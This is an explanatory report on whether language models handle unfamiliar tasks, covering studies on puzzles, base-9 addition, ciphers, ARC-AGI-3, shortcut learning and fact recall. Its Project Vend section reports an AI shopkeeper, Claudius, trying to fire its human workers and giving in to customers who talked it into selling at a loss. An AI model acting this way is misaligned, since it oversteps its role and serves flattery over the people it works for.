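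Researchers who train a small model themselves can control what text it learns from. Millière and Buckner cite a 2025 study by Kabir Ahuja and colleagues, who trained models only on text in which each verb stood next to its subject. The models still made verbs agree with their subjects when many words separated the two. Language models can therefore extrapolate in some cases, but they can fail oddly on a much simpler task.

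### A puzzle model that fails on the easiest boards

In the 15 puzzle, a player slides 15 numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. In *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, Bhatia (2026) invented a tiny language for writing out solutions. Each text lists the 16 squares of a scrambled board, then the tile that moves at each step, and ends with a full stop. Bhatia trained a small language model only on a conventional program's solutions to a million randomly scrambled boards.

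The model then solved all but two of 3,000 new boards, and on 2,996 of them it made exactly the moves the program would have made. It can't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from completion, it made a few moves and then lost by trying to slide a tile that was stuck. It also failed on a board with every tile already in place, where it only had to stop. It assigned its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

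Only about one random board in three million is within 20 moves of completion, so the million training boards probably included none. In that sense, the easy boards required extrapolation. Yet every solution in the training data passes through a board that is one move from completion. The training data therefore included the last move a million times, but always after many earlier moves, and almost certainly never with the nearly finished board written out at the start. Even when the training data are fully known, whether a case is familiar depends on whether one compares the positions or the text describing them.

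People usually learn in the opposite order, from easy boards to hard ones, so anyone who had watched the model solve 2,998 scrambled boards would expect it to solve the easy one. Dreyfus's objection predicts this pattern of nearly perfect results on new cases from the same source and confident errors elsewhere. A chatbot's training text is far more varied, so the chatbot may not have the same gaps. But the experiment shows that a model can answer thousands of new questions correctly and still have such a gap.

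### Addition in base 9

Researchers who study commercial models don't know the training data. One approach is to take a task that models do well and change a convention that people normally leave unstated. For example, 57 + 26 = 83 assumes base 10, in which a column carries when it reaches ten. In base 9 the method is the same, except that a column carries when it reaches nine. Adding 7 and 6 gives thirteen, which is one nine and four left over, so the last digit is 4 and the carry is 1. Then 5 + 2 + 1 = 8, and the answer is 84.

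Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, a different team from the one behind SaliTrap, built 11 tasks of this kind. In one, the model had to run programs in an imaginary version of the language Python that numbers the items in a list from 1 instead of 0. In another, it had to judge whether chess openings were legal after the knights and bishops had swapped places. The prompt always stated the new convention. To check that a model had taken it in, the researchers also asked an easier question, such as which number follows another in base 9. (After 18 comes 20.)

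GPT-4 got 90% of these easier questions right in base 9, but only 38.6% of its base-9 additions were correct, compared with 98.2% in base 10. The table shows its accuracy when it was prompted to think step by step.

| Base | Two-digit sums | Four-digit sums | Two-digit sums after 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 60.2% | 24.0% | 99.9% |
| 9 | 38.6% | 14.6% | 88.4% |
| 10 | 98.2% | 83.4% | 99.9% |
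| 11 | 56.5% | 8.9% | 86.9% |
| 16 | 74.0% | 9.1% | 88.7% |

GPT-4 did better on two-digit sums in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that a base's familiarity matters more than its closeness to base 10. The results for four-digit sums fit this less well, because GPT-4 did worse in base 16 than in base 9.

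Random guessing would almost never produce the right sum, so even 38.6% accuracy shows some ability to apply the new rule. The worked examples raised accuracy to 88.4%. The prompt had already stated the base, so the examples mainly showed how to carry out the sum. Wu and colleagues conclude that models do some reasoning and some reciting. They also found that models that did better under the usual conventions generally also did better under the changed ones.

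Wu and colleagues, who did not test people, suggest that people could adapt to base 9 if they had enough time. This is plausible, but even competent people would surely be slower in base 9 and would probably make more mistakes, so GPT-4's drop is weak evidence of brittleness. It is better evidence about how GPT-4 did ordinary addition. A system that had learned only a general method, with the base as one of its settings, would not lose 60 points when the base changed.

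The scores are out of date, since all four models are from early 2023. The test has also become less unusual. One of the datasets in *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) consists of sums in the same bases, and newer models may have trained on such material.

### Common and rare versions of the same task

Base 9 may be slightly harder than base 10 for anyone. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), McCoy, Yao and colleagues looked for pairs of tasks that have the same logic and difficulty, but where one is common on the internet and the other is rare. Their main example is the shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. People on web forums use a shift of 13 to hide spoilers, while a shift of 2 is rare.

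A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "Well, if they don't come, so be it" becomes "Jryy, vs gurl qba'g pbzr, fb or vg", which GPT-4 decoded correctly. With a shift of 2, it becomes "Ygnn, kh vjga fqp'v eqog, uq dg kv", which GPT-4 decoded as "Well, if there isn't cake, to be it". Over 100 sentences, GPT-4's accuracy was 82% for a shift of 1 and 76% for a shift of 3, but 2% for a shift of 2, even though a person who can count back one or three letters can also count back two.

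McCoy and colleagues had predicted this by considering what training rewards, which is predicting the next word of internet text. They also predicted that models would do better when the right answer was itself a likely piece of text. Their argument uses Bayes' rule, by which

*P*(output | input) ∝ *P*(input | output) × *P*(output).

Only one output fits a cipher's input, so a model that estimated the first factor on the right precisely could find the answer from that factor alone. When the estimate is imprecise, several candidates remain plausible, and the second factor favours the one that reads most like ordinary text. GPT-4 decoded a shift of 13 correctly 51% of the time when the hidden sentence was ordinary English and 13% when it was a jumble of words. The mistake about the cake illustrates this, since "if there isn't" is natural English but the wrong decoding.

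GPT-4 sorted words into alphabetical order correctly 80% of the time, but into reverse alphabetical order only 32% of the time. In C4, a large public collection of web text, "alphabetical order" is about 150 times as common as the reverse. For numbers, ascending and descending order are about equally common in C4, and GPT-4 scored 82% and 80% on them, so sorting backwards is not difficult for it in general.

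Frequency in C4 doesn't fully explain GPT-4's accuracy, though. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in C4, but GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3. McCoy and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's training text may differ from C4, which is a weakness of using a public collection to estimate what a model was trained on. Although GPT-4 processes tokens rather than letters, it spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly, so its errors don't come from lacking the information about letters that the cipher requires.

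McCoy and colleagues claim that rare tasks are harder for language models, not impossible. They mostly asked the models to answer immediately, without the intermediate steps that ought to give reasoning models an advantage.

### What writing out the steps changes

The same group repeated its tests on OpenAI's o1, one of the first reasoning models. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) reports that o1 did much better than earlier models on many of the tasks. The model still did better when the task was common or the answer was likely, though this effect was smaller than in earlier models.

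Later work on shift ciphers points the same way. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method that automatically generates instructions for a task. The instructions improved results on ciphers, especially for the rarer shifts, probably by explaining what to do when the count runs past the end of the alphabet. They also helped some weaker reasoning models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini at low reasoning effort. These models are old now, but they had evidently not mastered the procedure, which can be explained in one sentence.

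Even when a model writes out its steps, it can still give likely text instead of the right answer. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, correctly explained how to undo a letter shift of 3 and then decoded "udnler coptzh" as "ranker zlmqwe". The second word is right, but the first should be "rakibo". The model instead wrote an English word that looks a little like it.

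Unfamiliar problems often need more steps than those in training, and experiments have produced conflicting results on whether models can handle the extra steps. *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* (2025) tested two open-weight models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B-Instruct, on artificial tasks. Both models were trained on two-step problems. They solved problems of that length perfectly and failed almost completely at every other length. The paper concludes that they had learned a template tied to the training data rather than a procedure that works at any length.

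Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, reach a more favourable conclusion from a different kind of training. Their models trained on single steps and never on a complete solution, yet they could chain the steps together to solve longer problems. The paper also proves a limit on the expected error. If *Rᵢ* is the error on the *i*th kind of step and *k* is the number of tokens written per step, the error on the whole task is at most of the order of

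*k* × (*R*₁ + *R*₂ + … ).

The multiplier does not depend on the number of steps, so a longer chain can increase the total error only by adding more errors. Liang and colleagues found that it was crucial for the model to write down the current state of the problem at each step.

The difference in training may explain the disagreement. If every training problem has two steps, the rule "stop after two steps" fits the data as well as "stop when the problem is finished". Training on single steps doesn't teach a fixed length. More data doesn't always solve this, however. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) compares ordinary written reasoning with a recursive method that works on one subproblem at a time. With enough data, the two did about equally well on problems like those in training, but the recursive method did better outside that range. The paper's explanation is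 that a model which sees the whole chain of reasoning has more material from which to learn a wrong rule.

### Games without instructions

Another way to get unfamiliar tasks is to invent them and keep them secret. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a series of tests for AI systems, built a studio to produce new video games for this purpose and describes them in its paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each game shows a 64-by-64 grid of coloured cells, and the player has a few keys and can sometimes click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to discover both by trying things out. To count as new, a game must differ from existing video games and from the others in the set.

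The developers let ten members of the public try each game and kept it only if at least two of them completed all its levels. The paper's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person solves them all.

Scores depend on efficiency. If *h* is roughly the median number of actions taken by people who finished a level, and *a* is the number the model takes to finish it, the model's score for that level is (*h*/*a*)², with a cap for unusually fast play. A model that takes ten times as many actions as a person would get 1%. Later levels count for more, and in a game with five levels the first is worth one fifteenth of the total.

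In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score on ARC-AGI-3, 0.50%. A model could score about that much by finishing only the introductory level of four of the 55 games in the test set, as efficiently as a person. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.40% and GPT-5.4 scored 0.20%. The foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July. In September, its report *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave Astra 62.7% with the standard harness, the program that passes each screen to the model and each move back to the game. On the same day, Astra scored 99.9% with a second harness that uses OpenAI's own features for managing context, the text a model receives at each step.

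These results are strong evidence that language models can learn the rules of a new game. The test games are private, so Astra is unlikely to have memorised solutions to them. But they may not have been a new kind of task for Astra, because the format and 25 demonstration games had been public since March, and a developer could have generated millions of similar games for training.

The foundation believes that something like this had already happened with its two earlier tests, which used static puzzles. While working on one of them, Gemini 3 referred to colours by the tests' number code, although the prompt mentioned neither the code nor the name of the test. The foundation therefore made the private games in ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones. Outsiders cannot tell how much practice Astra had with games of this type. The March scores come closer to showing how models perform on a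 first encounter, but they are from older models and may have been low for another reason.

A model's score can depend heavily on its harness. In early tests on a variant of one public game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one that researchers had designed while studying a few of the other games. On another game, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. The model could therefore read the screens and play well when given a suitable strategy, but that strategy did not work for every game. The foundation concluded that scores obtained with such harnesses reflect the designers' intelligence as well as the model's.

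If OpenAI's features are general and help with any long task, 62.7% underestimates what Astra can learn, and 99.9% is what it can do when the right information stays in view. A person playing a game remembers earlier levels without help, but a model has only the text that the harness supplies. A harness that drops or buries an early discovery can therefore make the model fail at something it had worked out. The foundation considers the standard harness the fairer basis for comparing models because it gives them all the same conditions. Both scores still depend on the harness as well as the model, and Astra may perform differently in another program.

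ARC-AGI-3 also leaves out most of the background knowledge this report is about. Its designers excluded words, numbers, recognisable objects such as keys, and conventions such as green for "go". Players need to expect that objects persist and that things fall, but they don't need to know about guests, customers or car washes. A high score shows that a model can discover an unstated goal by experiment, but leaves open whether it can recognise one in an everyday situation.

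### Running a shop

Project Vend was almost the reverse, since it put a model in a familiar setting and left most of the background unstated for weeks. In 2025, Anthropic let its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office, consisting of a refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. According to Anthropic, the model, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web for products and email Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the experiment. Andon's employees restocked the shelves, and the company also acted as the wholesaler, which Claudius was not told.

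Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes the instructions given to Claudius, which said that it owned the vending machine, should make a profit by stocking popular products, and would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. They also gave the machine's capacity but left out nearly everything else that a shopkeeper takes for granted, such as which requests to refuse.

Claudius did badly in the first phase. According to Engadget's *Anthropic's Claude stocked a fridge with metal cubes*, it lost money on goods that should have had high profit margins and tried to fire its human workers. The Decoder reports that employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes and that it had an "identity crisis".

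In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius better tools, including customer-tracking software. It also added machines in New York and London and a second one in San Francisco. Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared. The Decoder attributes the improvement to better software and more bureaucracy, and says Claudius could still be manipulated and still made legal mistakes.

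Claudius sold at a loss even though it had very likely learned that shops must charge more than they pay. That fact is common in written text, and the instruction to make a profit made it clearly relevant. Claudius may have lost track of what an item had cost, which better records would help with. It may also have given in to customers because post-training had rewarded it for being agreeable, and The Decoder suggests that agents without strict guidelines are often too friendly. A human shopkeeper also needs records and rules, but most would not need a rule against letting customers persuade them to sell at a loss.

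Claudius's attempt to fire the workers looks more like a failure of background, because it required a mistaken belief about Claudius's position. But Claudius had no established role to go by, and few texts from before 2025 describe how a language model should behave as an employer.

The improvement in the second phase doesn't show which explanation is right, because Anthropic changed the models, tools and procedures over the same period and says there was no clean break between the phases. Running the old model with the new tools, and the new model with the old tools, would have separated these causes. It would also help to know how an inexperienced person would have done with the same instructions and customers, some of whom were trying to trick the shopkeeper.

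### Failing every time or only sometimes

Repeating a task gives another clue to the cause of an error. If an agent (a model that carries out a task through a series of actions) lacks a fact the task requires and can't guess it or look it up, it should fail every time. If it has the fact but uses it unreliably, it should fail on only some runs.

One way to measure this is to count a task as passed only if the agent succeeds on all *k* attempts. Suppose two agents each succeed on 90% of single attempts. The first has a 90% chance of success on every task, so its chance of passing all eight attempts at a task is 0.9⁸, or about 43%. The second always succeeds on nine tasks out of ten and always fails on the tenth, so its score stays at 90%. An average over single attempts doesn't show this difference. The first agent is more likely to have trouble using what it knows, and the second is more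 likely to lack something it needs. GPT-5 answered the car wash question correctly seven times out of ten, which looks like the first kind of failure, although guessing would also give mixed results.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) treats this kind of consistency as one part of reliability. Another part is robustness, which concerns whether performance declines gradually or collapses when conditions get worse. It argues that more capable agents are not automatically more reliable, so developers need to measure capability and reliability separately.

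Consistency matters more the longer an agent works. A shopkeeper that makes the right decision 99% of the time will make about three mistakes in 300 decisions and, if the mistakes are independent, has about a 5% chance of making none. The same agent would seem almost perfect on a test of single questions. Some of Claudius's failures may therefore be due more to the length of the job than to any special difficulty in running a shop.

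Occasional mistakes do less harm if the agent can tell when it is likely to make one. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* calls this predictability, and includes in it the ability to hand doubtful cases to someone else. Bhatia's puzzle model gave no such warning, since its confidence in its first wrong moves was over 97%. McCarthy had complained that expert systems also could not tell when they were likely to be wrong.

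## Whether failures show that the competence is missing

An agent that succeeds at a task on some runs and fails on others seems to have the competence the task requires but to use it unreliably. Many sceptics conclude instead that the agent lacks the competence.

1. A change that makes no difference to the right answer does not throw anyone who has background-dependent competence.
2. Such changes do throw language models.
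3. Language models therefore lack background-dependent competence.

In *Testing AI on language comprehension tasks reveals insensitivity to underlying meaning*, Dentella, Günther and colleagues (2024) make an argument of this kind about language understanding in general. They wrote questions with common verbs and simple grammar. One begins "John deceived Mary and Lucy was deceived by Mary" and asks whether Mary deceived Lucy. They asked seven models each question three times in each of two formats, one asking for a single word and one allowing a reply of any length. They also tested 400 people. The format made no reliable difference to people's accuracy, but most of the models did worse when they could answer at length. As a group, the models did no better than chance, and they often gave different answers to the same question.

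The scores are now out of date, and even at the time GPT-4 got 83% right. But newer models show milder versions of the same failures, and the argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion must dispute a premise.

### Changes that throw people

Competence does not require getting every version of a problem right, because irrelevant changes cause people to make mistakes too. A standard example is a puzzle devised by the psychologist Peter Wason in the 1960s. Four cards show D, K, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to check the rule that a card with a D has a 3 on its other side. The answer is the D and the 7, because a D behind the 7 would break the rule. Most people leave out the 7. But if the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over 18, and the cards show beer, cola, 25 and 16, most people correctly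 check the beer and the 16. The logic is the same, yet people's mistakes with the letter cards don't show that they are unable to work out who might be drinking illegally.

In 2024, Andrew Lampinen and colleagues gave this task and two other kinds of logic problem to people and to several language models. Both groups generally did better when everyday knowledge supported the right answer. This similarity is only weak evidence that the models, like people, draw on background knowledge when they reason. A conclusion that fits everyday knowledge is also more likely to appear in text, and the cipher experiments showed that GPT-4's answers were strongly biased toward likely text.

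Only 51 of the 400 participants answered all the questions about John, Mary and Lucy correctly, even though the questions were simple. Dentella and colleagues compare GPT-4 with those 51 when they argue that the best model is worse than the best people. The philosopher Cameron Buckner uses the term "anthropofabulation" for judging animals or machines against an inflated idea of human competence. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) applies the term to the expectation that a network should score almost perfectly on grammar, even though linguists routinely excuse people's slips.

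A more defensible premise is that an irrelevant change should lower a competent agent's performance little more than it lowers people's. The argument then needs a human comparison, which most studies of brittleness lack, and its conclusion becomes a matter of degree. On CORE-100, Llama 4 Scout was about half as selective as the human raters, so it has some of the competence, but much less than they do. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched the raters, so its result on that test is no evidence that the competence is missing.

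### What else a test demands

The argument also assumes that only a missing competence could have caused the failure. Competence is what a system can do, and performance is what it does on a given occasion. Noam Chomsky drew this distinction for language in 1965. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or fail despite having it because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, complain that researchers readily attribute a model's successes to something other than competence, but seldom attribute its failures to something other than a lack of it.

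To test whether a model can tell that "Every child has studied" is correct and "Every child have studied" is not, a researcher can show it both sentences and ask which is better, or compare the probabilities it gives them. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank found in 2024 that models, especially small ones, often do better by the second method. The first method also requires the model to make an explicit judgement about sentences, which is an additional skill. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a model fresh from pretraining cannot answer a false-belief test in the required format but may show the relevant competence in its probabilities.

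Comparisons between people and models can make the task harder for one side. An early study found that people did better than language models on sentences with clauses nested inside other clauses, but the people had instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had none of these. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between people and machines should respect the distinction between competence and performance, which would remove mismatches like this one.

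Too little computation can also hide an ability. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal processing as many times as the researcher allows before it produces a word. In the test sentence, someone putting glow sticks in jars "had to get larger jars because the ____ were too big". After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", and after more it favoured "glow sticks". The extra processing added no new facts, so the model must already have contained the information about jars that it used. This is only one sentence, but completing it correctly depends on the kind of unstated fact that background-dependent competence requires.

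### Which failures would count

The sceptic can reply that this defence is too easy, because a defender of language models can always blame a failure on the prompt, the format or a shortage of time, just as a water diviner who fails a controlled test can always blame the weather. If every failure can be excused, the claim that a model is competent predicts nothing.

Millière and Rathkopf treat a demand as auxiliary only if it makes performance worse and is conceptually independent of the ability being tested. We can therefore ask anyone who blames a failure on such a demand to name it, remove it and show that the model recovers. In one kind of letter puzzle, for instance, ABC becomes ABE, and the solver must change MNO in the same way, to MNQ, by moving the last letter on two places. Taylor Webb and colleagues found in 2023 that language models matched or beat the average person on such puzzles.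 When Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, the models did worse, and Lewis and Mitchell concluded that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's team replied that the shuffled version requires counting places in the alphabet, which models do badly without a program to help. This is a reasonable defence because it can be tested. If a model still fails when it can run a counting program, trouble with counting doesn't explain the failure.

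Fewer failures can be excused this way when the competence is background-dependent, because the relevant fact has to stay unstated. A test can change the answer format or allow more time to reason without stating that fact. Telling the model that the couch is heavy states it, and even a warning that the question contains a trap gives it some help. If ideal conditions could include a helper who supplies the background, MYCIN would have had common sense too, since the physician using it remembered that the patient needed to stay alive.

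So Llama 4 Scout's failures on CORE-100 still count against it, even though it could use the missing fact once the prompt stated it. Failures on SaliTrap also still count against the models that identified a plan as impossible when asked directly.

A failure is the strongest evidence that the competence is missing if it persists when the model may answer freely and reason first, if people seldom make the same mistake, and if the question has no other sensible reading. GPT-5.4's frequent failures on the presence questions in HOB come close to meeting these conditions. The model could reply at length and nobody had told it the missing fact, but no comparison group of people answered the questions.

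Researchers have proposed several explanations for failures that do count, and these lead to different predictions.

| Reading | When the model should fail | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | When the shortcut and the right answer come apart | Training examples in which the shortcut gives the wrong answer |
| Definition without use | When it has to apply a concept that it can define | Practice in applying the concept |
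| Failed recall | When the question gives cues unlike those in training | Time to reason, or a better cue |
| Uneven competence | On tasks that people would not expect to be hard | Testing and training each skill separately |

### Shortcuts

In a 2020 review of many cases of shortcut learning, Robert Geirhos and colleagues point out that animals and students take shortcuts too. A student may memorise answers for an exam, for example.

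The clearest case in language comes from a test called HANS, which Thomas McCoy, Ellie Pavlick and Tal Linzen published in 2019. The task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The standard training collection includes pairs in which every word of the second sentence also occurs in the first. The second sentence follows in 2,158 of these pairs and does not follow in 261, so a model can do well by looking for shared words. HANS contains pairs that share words in this way but in which the second sentence does not follow, such as "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".

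BERT, the best model tested, got about 84% on the usual test. On HANS, it was nearly always right when the shortcut gave the right answer, but it scored far below the 50% expected from guessing when the shortcut gave the wrong one. Its errors were concentrated where the shortcut fails, whereas a model that was merely bad at grammar would have made mistakes on both kinds of example. This pattern is the best behavioural evidence that a model is using a shortcut.

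The researchers then added examples like those in HANS to the training data, and BERT stopped making most of these errors. It had been able to learn the distinction, but the original data did little to teach it. In a follow-up, McCoy and two colleagues trained 100 copies of BERT on the original task, varying only random details of the training. All 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the usual test. On pairs that swap subject and object, such as a doctor visiting a lawyer and the lawyer visiting the doctor, they scored anywhere from 0% to 66%. Dreyfus had predicted that networks that agree on familiar cases could differ in this way on others.

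The car wash question partly resembles HANS, with distance instead of shared words as the shortcut. On HANS, BERT almost ignored the grammar that should have changed its answer, whereas the need to bring the car influenced every model that Li and colleagues examined, though often not enough. Most models in CORE-100 also switched their choice when a small edit removed the constraint. A shortcut therefore seems to be only one of several influences on current models' answers.

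Shortcuts can also inflate scores without causing any visible failure. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compared reasoning models with people on grid puzzles built around simple concepts, and asked them to state the rule behind each puzzle. The models' rules suggested that their accuracy could overestimate their grasp of the intended concepts.

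### Correct definitions and wrong uses

GPT-4o correctly explained what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, but the text it wrote for one did not rhyme, as it then seemed to recognise. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that no human would give this combination of answers.

Mancoridis and colleagues argue that short exams work for people because people misunderstand concepts in relatively few ways. For example, somebody who thinks that a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get all haikus wrong in the same way. An examiner can therefore pick a small set of questions, which they call a keystone, such that any person who answers them all correctly will also judge every other definition or example of the concept correctly. A model has potemkin understanding if it answers the keystone questions correctly but misjudges other definitions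 or examples. If models can misunderstand concepts in ways that people do not, passing a human exam does not show that they understand them.

To test this, the researchers used definitions as keystones. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to apply the concepts that they had defined correctly. They failed 40% of the tasks that asked for a new example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. When they had to judge whether an example was valid, they were wrong about 28% of the time. (The paper reports 55%, because it scales this rate so that guessing counts as 100%.)

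The LessWrong post *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper* objects that students also memorise definitions they cannot apply. If so, a definition may not be a keystone even for people, which is central to the argument. Mancoridis and colleagues partly anticipated this problem. When they also required several correct judgements before crediting a model with the concept, its results on further examples improved only modestly. But they had no human comparison group, only a selection of mistakes that they thought no competent person would make. A person might also give GPT-4o's combination of answers, since someone improvising a verse may blurt out a bad rhyme and immediately notice that it is bad.

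A further experiment is harder to explain away. The researchers had each model produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked it in a separate query whether its own text was an example. On average, the models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases. GPT-4o did so in 32%, while the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 did so in no more than 2%. A model that had learned a wrong but stable version of a concept would give consistent answers, so GPT-4o's contradictions must have another cause. Despite its consistency, DeepSeek-R1 was not better overall at applying concepts than DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model. It was slightly better at judging examples but clearly worse at editing them.

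*PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) repeated the idea with newer models and grid puzzles from ARC-AGI-1, the oldest ARC Prize test. The usual task is to infer a rule from a few examples and apply it to a new grid. *PotARCin* also required models to write the rule as a program, tell valid examples from corrupted ones, invent an example, repair a corrupted one, and work backwards from a result to a possible starting grid. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, solved between 63% and 89% of the puzzles in the usual way, but passed all five other tasks on only 21% to 58%.

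Some of that gap arises simply from requiring five passes instead of one. A model with an independent 85% chance of passing each task would pass all five only 44% of the time (0.85⁵). To separate this effect from a real split between stating a rule and using it, the researchers retested GPT-5.4 on 20 puzzles for which it had passed all five tasks. Trying each task once exposed a failure in 25.5% of trials, while trying a single typical task five times exposed one in 20.2%. Without the task of inventing an example, the figures were 15.0% and 14.4%. Most of these failures therefore look like ordinary unreliability, which repeating any one task would have revealed. However, the comparison could not detect rules that GPT-5.4 can state but never use, because it included only puzzles on which the model had already passed every task.

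Beger and colleagues see stronger evidence in the models' own programs. When a model had written a correct program but got another task wrong, its program was consistent with the wrong answer only 21.1% of the time. They call this direct evidence of a potemkin-like failure. But a correct program will be inconsistent with nearly every wrong answer, so the calculation largely guarantees a low figure. It would help to know how often people who can state a rule fail to apply it in these five ways, but nobody has measured this.

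### Stored facts that models fail to recall

A model may also fail because the question does not retrieve a fact it has stored. In 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues described a failure they called the reversal curse. They trained models on statements about invented people, each giving a name and then a description, such as the composer of a certain piece. The models could give the description when prompted with the name, but given the description, they were no more likely to produce the right name than a random one.

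The pattern was similar for facts about real people. GPT-4 correctly answered questions like "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?" 79% of the time, but when given the parent's name and asked for the famous child, it was right 33% of the time. Models had no difficulty reversing a fact when the prompt stated it. They could draw the inference, but training on a fact in one direction had not made it available in the other.

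A model that fails may never have stored the connection in a usable form, or it may have stored it but been unable to retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, a Google Research study. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original text up to the missing name and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question. To test whether it knew the fact, they asked four questions without the text, two in each direction and each worded differently.

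If *g*(*q*) is the share of correct answers to prompt *q* over eight attempts, leaving out answers that the grader could not call right or wrong, the definitions are:

- **Encoded:** *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for at least one of the two prompts that include the text.
- **Known:** *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for all four questions that do not.

The strongest models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall 26% to 34% without written reasoning and 11% or 12% with it. Rare facts were harder to recall than popular ones. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited, but it directly recalled only 63.3% of the encoded rare facts, compared with 84.6% of the encoded popular ones.

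The two definitions exaggerate the gap somewhat, because a fact needs one success to count as encoded and four to count as known. A model with an independent 95% chance of passing each question would know only 81% (0.95⁴) of the facts, even if no question was harder for it than the others. But this does not explain why written reasoning helped more with encoded facts. Among facts that a reasoning model did not know directly, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded ones and at most 20% of the rest. Since the questions needed no chain of inferences, Calderon and colleagues plausibly conclude that reasoning mostly helped the models retrieve what they had stored.

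They also offer a new explanation of the reversal curse. GPT-5 passed 82.9% of the questions in the original direction and 74% of the reversed ones. In multiple-choice form, reversed questions were no harder, so the researchers infer that the models had stored the connection in both directions and only failed to recall it. That doesn't follow, because once "Oasis" is among the options, a model can go from the band to the club, which is the direction it learned. The result shows that the model stored the fact, but storing it in one direction only could have produced the same result.

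Changes in wording, by contrast, made no reliable difference in 104 statistical comparisons, which suggests that not every superficial change disrupts a language model's performance.

The same explanation may not apply to the car wash failures, even though the models surely have the fact that a car wash cleans only cars that are there. Calderon and colleagues always asked directly for the fact they wanted. The car wash question is about walking and driving, so the model has to identify the car's location as relevant before it can recall that fact. Dreyfus's critique was about that earlier step. Reasoning may help with it too, as Jo's experiments with written-out goals suggest, but a test of encyclopedia facts cannot measure how often the step fails.

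### Uneven in unfamiliar places

"Jagged intelligence" is a recent term for performing very well on some problems and surprisingly poorly on similar ones. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argues that people who have one skill often have similar ones. Tests designed for people depend on this, and on the test-taker not having memorised much of the internet. A bar exam score can therefore be useful evidence of a law graduate's abilities but much weaker evidence of a model's.

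For example, Beger and colleagues found that Kimi K2.5 solved 63% of grid puzzles in the usual way, against 73% for MiniMax M2.5, but passed all five further tasks on 39% of the puzzles, against MiniMax's 21%. Choosing between them by the usual score would have favored the model with the less flexible grasp of the rules. Bhatia's puzzle model, which fails only on the easy boards, is an extreme case.

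Jaggedness weakens the sceptic's argument as well as the enthusiast's. If a person seriously told us to walk to the car wash to get our car washed, we might reasonably doubt that they could plan a birthday party, because in people such lapses tend to go together. In a model, one lapse does not reliably predict others. It shows that the model lacks something needed for that question, but we have to test separately whether the model can plan a party.

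"Jagged" explains little, though, because shortcuts and failed recall would each produce an uneven pattern. Calling models jagged also assumes that human abilities are the smooth standard, when they would look uneven by a different one. People recognise a friend's face in a crowd without effort but struggle to multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads.

### Evidence from inside the models

Behaviour alone cannot show how a system gets its answers. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table of possible exchanges. It would perform excellently, but few people would call it intelligent. Millière and Buckner point out that language models are not such tables, since they produce text that is not in their training data. Finding out what they do instead requires examining their internal computations.

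The clearest example of a general procedure comes from a tiny network. Neel Nanda and colleagues trained it to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113, so that 100 + 20 gives 7. Inside, they found that it treated each number as an angle, like the position of a hand on a clock with 113 hours. To add *a* and *b*, it combined the two rotations and gave each possible answer *c* a score based on

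cos(2π*k*(*a* + *b* − *c*)/113),

for a few whole numbers *k*. This is largest, at 1, when *c* is the right remainder, and so the method works for every pair of numbers, including pairs that the network never trained on.

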